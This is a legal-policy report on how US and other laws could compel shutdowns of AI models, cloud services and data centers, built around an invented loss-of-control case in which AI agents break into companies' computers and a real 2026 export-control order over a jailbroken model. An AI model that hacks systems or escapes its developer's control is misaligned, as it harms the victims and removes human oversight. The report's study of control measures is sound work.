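# National emergency powers to shut down data centers, cloud services and AI developers

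## What a shutdown order is and how to compare the laws behind it

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop or restrict an AI model, a cloud service or a data center. A government might issue one because criminals are using a model to break into computer networks, or because agents built on the model (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) are breaking in themselves. The most serious reason would be loss of control, where people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. In any of these cases, officials may have only hours to act, and the company that built the model may not agree there is an emergency.

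Legislatures have written very little law specifically for shutdown orders. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty statutes, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the forty covers the servers a model runs on, their chips or the power supply. A government that needed to act quickly would therefore turn to older laws on trade, war production, communications or public emergencies, as the US government did in June 2026, when an export-control order took two Anthropic models offline.

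### Who runs an AI service

At least five businesses can be involved in producing one chatbot answer. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) made the model and controls its weights, which are the numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A cloud provider runs the servers that do the inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Another company may own the building. Network carriers connect it to the outside world, and an electricity supplier powers it. "Compute operator" here means whichever company runs the servers, whether a cloud provider or the owner of the data center.

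AI developers often do not own the machines they use. The research group Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's database of data centers lists Amazon as the company behind the New Carlisle site that serves Anthropic (1,037 megawatts) and Oracle as the one behind OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 megawatts). Landlords can also be companies other than the familiar cloud providers. OpenAI has taken a 20-year lease on a planned 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank business, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. At Google and Meta, by contrast, the parent company owns both the AI laboratory and an enormous stock of computers, so an order to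 one corporate group could cover most of the layers.

When the layers belong to different companies, a law that covers one may not cover the others. A statute about telephone and internet carriers may give officials no power over a developer, and a statute about AI providers may not bind a landlord. Perez describes the result as a mismatch, in which the party with legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, while the party that first sees the danger may have neither the authority nor the means. The problem is worse when developers use several sites or share them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of both New Carlisle and Colossus 1, a site that belongs to SpaceXAI, so an order that closed either one could leave Anthropic's models running in the other. It also lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, where an order against one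 company would also affect the other if it were not narrowly targeted.

AI agents add one more party, the firm hosting the program that carries out the model's requests. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request to send it. A separate program, which holds the password to the email account, does the sending, and it usually runs on another firm's servers. If the developer stops the model, the program can still finish the instructions it has already received. If the host shuts down the program instead, the model stays available to everyone else, and someone can restart the program elsewhere.

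### Five kinds of order

"Shut it down" can mean several different legal commands, addressed to different people.

| Order | Who can carry it out | What it can miss or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model | The developer | Copies of the weights in other hands; instructions already sent |
| Stop a building's servers | The compute operator, the building's owner or the electricity supplier | The same model in another building; other customers lose service |
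| Disconnect a network | Network carriers, or whoever manages the site's connections | The servers keep running behind the cut |
| Preserve or hand over data | Whoever holds the logs and weights | Stops nothing by itself |
| Take over a facility | Officials, with staff who know the equipment | Other sites; officials may be unable to run what they hold |

*AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that a shutdown order can be precise even when it is directed at a company far removed from the developer. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or shut down entirely. The difficulty is knowing which address or chip to target. The developer is likely to know that best, but may not help in a dispute.

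A shutdown is technically hardest once a model has left the data centers that officials know about. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to restricting AI work at data centers, for instance with switches that disable the chips. They place controls built into the chips themselves in their lowest category of readiness, which covers techniques without working prototypes. They warn that preventing the use of powerful model weights becomes very hard once the weights reach the public or malicious actors. An order to secure the weights can therefore matter as much as an order to stop the model.

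The orders can also interfere with each other. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs of what a model was asked, what it answered and what it did, which investigators need to find out what happened. Perez adds that no halt at any layer undoes what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. A government that wants to both stop a system and preserve the evidence has to consider which to do first, and may need a separate legal power for each.

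### Why a power to compel production is not a power to stop

Many of governments' emergency powers over industry exist to increase the supply of something. The best-known American example is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the law's main power lets the president move a government order to the front of a company's queue, require a capable company to accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In a plainer example, the US Department of Energy used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned closing date, at a net cost of $53 million for the first 90 days (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency"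 in Context and in Court*).

None of this transfers easily to a shutdown. A shutdown order requires a company to stop work, whereas the power to make it perform a contract lets an official demand work. If a government request moves to the front of the queue, the model keeps running and serves the government first.

The allocation power is the only part of the DPA that could arguably support a shutdown order. It lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense requires, and a government lawyer could argue that the right allocation for a dangerous model is zero. The wording may allow that reading. But presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, so there is little past practice to cite, and Rozenshtein notes that courts grow skeptical when agencies claim vast authority from ambiguous text. In an emergency, a government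 lawyer would prefer a statute with explicit words such as "suspend", "close" or "prohibit".

Conversely, a law that only gives the power to make a company stop does not require the company to explain itself, keep its records or give anyone a copy of the model weights.

### What an emergency statute is

An emergency statute grants powers that take effect only when someone in authority finds that a certain kind of crisis exists. Some countries' constitutions give the head of state sweeping powers in an emergency. In the United States, however, the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, as Goitein explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) distinguishes powers continuously available to the president from powers that Congress has delegated by statute. A later edition calls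 some of the delegated powers "standby authorities", which a president activates by declaring an emergency.

The U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure. The president first declares a national emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Before anyone can use an emergency power, the president must name the provisions of law that he or his officials intend to use, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. The Act sets no waiting period, so the president can declare the emergency and name the provisions in a single document.

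The Act lets a president who declares an emergency use powers in other statutes, about 150 provisions by a Brennan Center count that Kranz cites, but it contains no shutdown power of its own. It does not define "emergency", require particular findings or provide for judicial review. The limits come from the other statutes, which often set their own conditions, so a president who has validly declared an emergency may still not meet the conditions of the provision he wants to use. Some agency powers do not depend on the Act. The Department of Energy can use section 202(c) without a presidential declaration, and a declaration alone would not be enough to authorize its use.

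Ending an emergency is slower than starting one. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice, in the last 90 days, that it continues. The president can end it earlier by proclamation, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. Each house must meet every six months to consider such a vote. The Act gives a committee 15 days to report the resolution and the full house three more days to vote, and the other house then gets the same time. The process can therefore take 36 days even if the houses agree, and either house may set a different timetable. The president can then veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. At a Supreme Court hearing in November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch called this "a one-way ratchet". Ending the emergency does not by itself undo action that officials have already taken under it.

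### Five questions for every law

Laws as different as a trade statute and a telecommunications act become comparable if one puts the same questions to each of them.

One point of comparison is the trigger, the finding or event that the law requires before anyone can use the power. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has an unusually direct one. It lets officials call for the emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. That would cover a model tampering with hospital equipment but probably not one emptying bank accounts. Who judges whether the event has happened also matters, and Perez finds that AI laws often leave that judgment to the company they regulate.

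How quickly an order can be issued depends partly on who has to sign it. A president, a minister, an agency head and a judge differ in how easily staff can reach them on a weekend and how much legal argument they will want before signing. The head of any central government agency can use the Korean power, but Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency because no dedicated body stands ready to use it. The recipient also has to know that the signature is real, and a night manager at a data center could be fooled by an impostor. Perez recounts a similar mistake by an AI agent, which shut itself down and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to the owner's.

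How long an order takes to have effect depends on both legal and physical steps. A statute may require notice, a hearing or a chance to correct the fault before an order binds anyone. Someone then has to find the right servers, turn them off and check that the activity has stopped.

A power's reach is the persons, property and acts it covers. It determines whether an order can go only to the developer or also to the compute operator, the landlord and the carrier, and whether the order can apply to a purely domestic service. Remote access is a recurring problem. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) points out that when customers use a model over the internet, the weights never leave the developer's servers. A rule about exporting weights would therefore not affect ordinary users' access.

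The last question is who can overturn the order, and when. A company that receives a DPA order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. According to Rozenshtein, a judge can sometimes grant one within days. Full review takes far longer. The Energy Department's first Campbell order expired in August 2025. In January 2026, when the plant was on its third order, Kranz reported that the parties had not finished their written arguments in any of the court challenges to these orders. If an order lasts only days or weeks, the signer's decision may therefore be final in practice.

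### The test case

This report applies each law to the same invented emergency, called the test case. A US developer runs its model on servers it rents from a compute operator. The servers are in a third company's data center, where other customers also run their work.

At six o'clock on a Friday evening, officials conclude that agents running on the model are breaking into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's test agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They also conclude that the developer can no longer constrain the agents. They know of no foreign government or company behind the attacks, though the service has customers abroad. They want the model stopped by midnight, the servers stopped if that fails, and the logs and weights preserved and handed over.

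The developer refuses. It says the evidence is weak, its engineers are already fixing the fault, and the weights are its most valuable property. It keeps one copy of the weights in its own storage and a working copy on the rented servers, where the compute operator may be able to read it.

These assumed facts make a shutdown easier for the government than real ones would, since the model runs at a single site and no outsider has stolen a copy. When the law of a country other than the United States applies, the developer is still American, but the building is in that country. The compute operator and the building's owner are willing to obey a valid order, but neither will act on a phone call alone, because each has a contract to keep its customer running.

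## The US export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The closest real event to the test case also began on a Friday evening, June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the department granted a licence. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

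### From release to restoration

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that spot and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company said that officials had also approved the launch, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

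Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon invests in Anthropic and operates some of the computing infrastructure it uses. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

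Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order.

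Negotiations started immediately. On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and officials at the Commerce Department. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day.

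### How an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone's access

The order's reported wording did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, so US citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 all weekend. The export regulations define a "foreign person" as, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with organizations not incorporated in the United States.

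To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality, which it could not reliably do in real time. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Seattle is still a foreign person. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic would have been in breach while it built such a check, and it therefore suspended access for everyone.

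The worldwide shutdown therefore depended on a gap in Anthropic's records of its users' citizenship and nationality, and that gap may close. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this data. A developer that held such data could respond to an identical letter by cutting off only foreign users. Officials would then need a different order to stop the model for everyone.

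The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who remained barred for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. During a loss-of-control incident, shutting out those researchers could be worse than leaving the foreign customers connected.

### Two accounts of the danger

The administration presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability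 (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic thought there was very little to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It also said that the flaws it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

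By June 30 Anthropic had tested this more fully and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But the company reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several of its own older models.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a large commercial interest in the outcome. Still, outsiders had access to the other models and could check the claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. The government's evidence is harder to assess because officials never published it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July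 that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous weakness, but the public evidence supports Anthropic's description of this weakness better than the government's.

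The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the letter came. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic received an informal warning and rejected it. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in a letter of June 18, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when officials had first raised the concern, through what channel, and whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the fault. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Some observers already suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had earlier labeled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge has since ruled that the designation was retaliation, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*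 reported.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute for controlling exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited one provision of each.

The statutory provision behind the order was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Under that section, the president first runs an interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Secretary then controls the export of those technologies. The text on govinfo allows the Secretary to use interim controls, such as telling a person that an export now requires a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power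 before.

The second step is fast, but it appears to depend on the first. The House members asked whether the department had completed the required interagency and public-notice process before treating these models as an emerging technology. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence, does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. He may be right about letters in general, but that does not show that anyone had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through the process in section 4817, and a court reviewing the order could have given that omission considerable weight.

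The regulation Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b), concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added these controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). Under the general rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is intended for a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence even if the exporter lacks that knowledge, by notifying the exporter that it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a use or user.

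This trigger suits an emergency because officials have to find only a risk. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he gave no supporting facts. The difficulty is that the order went far beyond this finding, turning a risk of diversion to a handful of countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person, including those in allied countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for the risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

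Letters of this kind are otherwise routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the department has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually to restrict dealings with particular parties in China. Nvidia received some in 2025. The letters are private, they take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation, and the recipient gets no hearing. A company that ignores one risks punishment, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his. This process let one cabinet officer act within an afternoon, before anyone outside the department had tested the order's factual or legal basis.

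### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Even a properly issued letter can require a licence only for something the export regulations cover. The department therefore had to treat people as receiving an export when they type a question into Fable 5 and read the answer.

An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer who shows restricted chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has exported them to China.

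A user of Fable 5 receives much less than that colleague does. The user gets an answer to each prompt, but the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* works through the regulations and concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch".

Most of the material against the department's position comes from the department itself. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the position that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology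 or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

One of the two serious arguments on the other side concerns distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access to the model looks more like a transfer of technology than the older cloud cases did.

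The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The analogy is good but not perfect, since Anthropic says it has observed distillation. Even so, distillation would better justify limits on suspicious bulk use than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

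Rozenshtein offers the other argument, that the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might meet that definition, and the user would clearly have received it, which avoids the problem that the weights never leave the server.

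It does not fit the letter, however, because Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone develop. Nearly all of Fable 5's output has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking every foreign user in advance, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous answers, and that again depends on the disputed jailbreak. The department would also have to explain how answers the model has not yet written differ from the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

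Even if access does count as a release, Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was exempt. The regulations exempt software that a company has already disseminated widely, and Anthropic had offered the model to the general public for three days. It could have argued first that users never received the model, and then that, if they did, hundreds of millions of people already had it.

Congress has meanwhile considered giving BIS the power that the letter relied on. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign persons' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when the department lifted the order at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that existing law falls short. That reading is reasonable, but a pending bill is weak evidence of what an earlier statute means, because legislators sometimes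 legislate only to remove doubt about existing law.

The department's theory was probably wrong as applied to ordinary users. It was much stronger for the weights, because handing a copy of them to a foreign person would transfer the technology itself. A rule limited to the weights would have left Fable 5 online, so the part of the order with the best legal support could not have caused the shutdown. The Treasury's sanctions powers under IEEPA already cover some cloud services, but they come from a different statute with its own limits.

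### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, who lost access along with everyone else. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

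Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also claimed that the model and its outputs are "informational materials", a protected category related to free speech. A customer also has to show that the government, not its supplier, caused its injury. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed a command under threat of enforcement. The government might have replied that the letter never required Anthropic to cut off Americans, but that would not have helped much against Legion, whose developers were in Canada.

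The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order had lasted only a week after the complaint, too short for full review of a new legal question. If the government lifts each future order within a few weeks, and the developer prefers to negotiate, the export theory may stay in use for years without a judge ruling on it.

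### What Anthropic gave in return

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Spencer Fane points out that the letter has no criteria for deciding when either condition is met, and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

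Anthropic had also changed the product by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

The government won these substantial concessions with a licensing letter, and some of them concern models that did not yet exist. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Asked in July how officials could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination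 of the models". OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, at the government's request. By September, Lutnick was telling Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026) that his department trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked."

### How far the same letter would go in the test case

The June order shows that the US government can get a leading model taken offline in one evening, though how long officials deliberated beforehand is not public. They needed one signature and did not have to declare a national emergency. They also did not have to find the right servers or persuade a data-center manager, because Anthropic knew how to withdraw its models and chose to do so while disputing the order.

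The developer in the test case refuses. Commerce could still send it a letter by six o'clock. Officials could make the required finding because they need only a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the service has customers abroad. But the letter would not physically stop the model. The developer could reply that remote access is not an export and keep the model running, at the risk of penalties that the government would have to pursue afterwards. It could also comply by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. Agents working for a US customer, or for the developer itself, might involve no transfer to a foreign person, in which case they could keep breaking into computers past midnight without violating the order.

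Writing to the compute operator would not solve this. Anthropic's models were also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic alone, so it doesn't establish what a cloud provider must do when its customer resists. A second letter could tell the operator that it too needs a licence for exports, but it could not require the operator to turn off servers that are doing domestic work. A letter could also lawfully forbid the developer to send its stored copy of the weights abroad or give it to a foreign person, but not make the developer hand over that copy or the logs.

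## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US)

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main statute behind modern US sanctions. Its wording includes "block", "prohibit" and "direct and compel", terms that were missing from Lutnick's export-control letter. A president can use these powers against a named company within an evening, but only over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A US developer running its own model on US servers may have very little such property.

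### From a threat to a signed order

Before using the act's powers, the president must identify a threat and declare a national emergency over it. The statute's opening section, in the U.S. Code (2000), requires the threat to be "unusual and extraordinary", to have its source wholly or substantially outside the United States, and to endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. The statute, as published by OFAC, the Treasury Department's sanctions office, also requires a new declaration for each new threat.

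Once the emergency exists, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the president to investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost any dealing in property with a foreign interest. This includes buying, holding, using or transferring the property, and exercising any right over it. The president can act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so a short written instruction is enough. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterwards, but he does not need its approval. These provisions do not require him to warn the company or give it a hearing.

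An order can take effect on signature if the president drafts it that way. One that names a company and blocks its property immediately binds everyone under US jurisdiction. If the order instead tells a cabinet secretary to decide which dealings to ban, it binds nobody until the secretary has done so. President Trump's August 2020 order against the video app TikTok left that decision to the commerce secretary, whose department published its list of banned dealings six weeks later.

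In 2001, Congress added the power to block property "during the pendency of an investigation". This power is particularly useful in an emergency because it lets officials freeze property before they have established the facts.

### What blocking would do to a developer

Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. Nobody under US jurisdiction may deal in it without a government licence. If Treasury blocked all of a developer's property, its bank could not release its money and its customers could not pay it. The compute operator owns the servers, so the freeze would not cover them directly, but the developer could no longer use its contractual right to run a model on them. Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain "cloud-based services", as the Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order notes.

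A block would not by itself switch off a program that was already running. Officials would be wise to also explicitly instruct the compute operator to stop the developer's work on its servers, relying on the words "direct and compel".

Banks and cloud providers can carry out an IEEPA order without the developer's cooperation. Under the U.S. Code, complying with an order discharges a compute operator's contractual obligation to its customer, and no court can hold a person liable for acting in good faith in reliance on the statute. That seems to protect an operator even if a judge later finds the order unlawful. An operator that disobeys risks a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful violations are crimes.

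A complete freeze could also hinder the response. The developer would be unable to pay the engineers trying to fix the model, or the storage bills for the logs that investigators need. Treasury would have to license those payments the same evening.

The president can freeze property much more easily than he can confiscate it. He may confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that had a part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power to confiscate Iraqi government funds in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. The power would not let a president confiscate an American developer's model weights.

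### Where a foreign interest could come from

The statute requires the threat and the property each to have a foreign connection. If foreign hackers misused an American model, the threat would be foreign, but the model and the servers would still belong to Americans.

Foreign customers are the easiest source of a foreign interest to find, since every large AI service has them. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order on electrical equipment, treats a foreigner's interest in a supply contract as enough. By the same reasoning, a subscriber in Toronto has an interest in her contract with the developer, and the president could prohibit the developer from fulfilling it. It is much harder to argue that she has an interest in the model or the servers. Foreign customers alone would therefore support an order to cut off foreign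 accounts, but probably not one to shut down the service.

The government could also point to foreign investors. The statute requires only "any interest", which favors a broad reading, but a shareholder owns shares in a company, not its servers. If a Norwegian fund's 1% stake were enough, a president who had declared a suitable emergency could freeze almost any large American company, and a court would want good evidence that Congress intended this. A foreign landlord would be a better basis, because its interest is in the building itself. For example, a subsidiary of SoftBank, a Japanese company, is leasing the planned Ohio campus to OpenAI.

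Officials can block the property of foreign attackers. A later addition to IEEPA covers people who knowingly engage in economic or industrial espionage in cyberspace. Officials could use it to freeze a hacker's account with the developer and any servers the hacker had rented. The developer's other customers would keep their access.

IEEPA fits best when the model belongs to a foreign company. If a Chinese company ran its own model on rented servers in Virginia, it would own the weights and hold the rental contract, and officials could block both. The case would be weaker if an American company ran its own copy of a Chinese model from publicly released weights, because the Chinese company might have no interest in that copy beyond the licence terms.

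### The exemption for information

Even where there is a foreign interest, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress passed this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. An older exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

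These exemptions defeated the closest thing to a shutdown order that a president has tried under IEEPA. In 2020 the Trump administration argued that China's government could use the Chinese-owned app TikTok to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department prohibited other companies from supplying what the app needed to work, rather than ordering TikTok itself to close. Its ban on app-store distribution was due to start on September 27, and its bans on internet hosting, content delivery and network connections on November 12. The law firm O'Melveny describes similar bans on services to the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

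Judges blocked all of the restrictions on WeChat and TikTok. In the WeChat case, the court relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The two TikTok courts relied on IEEPA but disagreed about what "indirectly" means in the statute.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania judged the bans by their effect, whatever the government's aim. She reasoned that they regulated informational materials because they would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with users abroad. When the government objected that this reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress itself had created one.

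In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked at the government's purpose instead. He suggested that the government might be able to shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but could not do so to stop the flow of news, even by acting only against the paper's ink suppliers or web hosts. TikTok won under this test too, because the government's documents listed stopping propaganda as a goal.

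An order to stop AI agents from breaking into computers would probably pass Nichols's test, because it targets the break-ins and any loss of information is a side effect. But officials would have to be careful about what they wrote in their decision documents, because Nichols relied on those to identify the government's goals and gave little weight to what its lawyers said later. Under Beetlestone's test, the same order could fail if it also stopped millions of people from exchanging information across borders.

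The government would have one good answer to Beetlestone, which is that a chatbot's output looks custom-made because the chatbot writes each answer for one user. She accepted an earlier appeals court's distinction between mass-produced material, which the exemption protects, and material custom-made for a particular purchaser, which the president may regulate. But she was also concerned about the loss of a platform that hundreds of millions of people used to exchange information, and a popular chatbot has an audience of that size. Nobody knows how an appeals court would rule. Both TikTok rulings were preliminary, and neither binds other courts.

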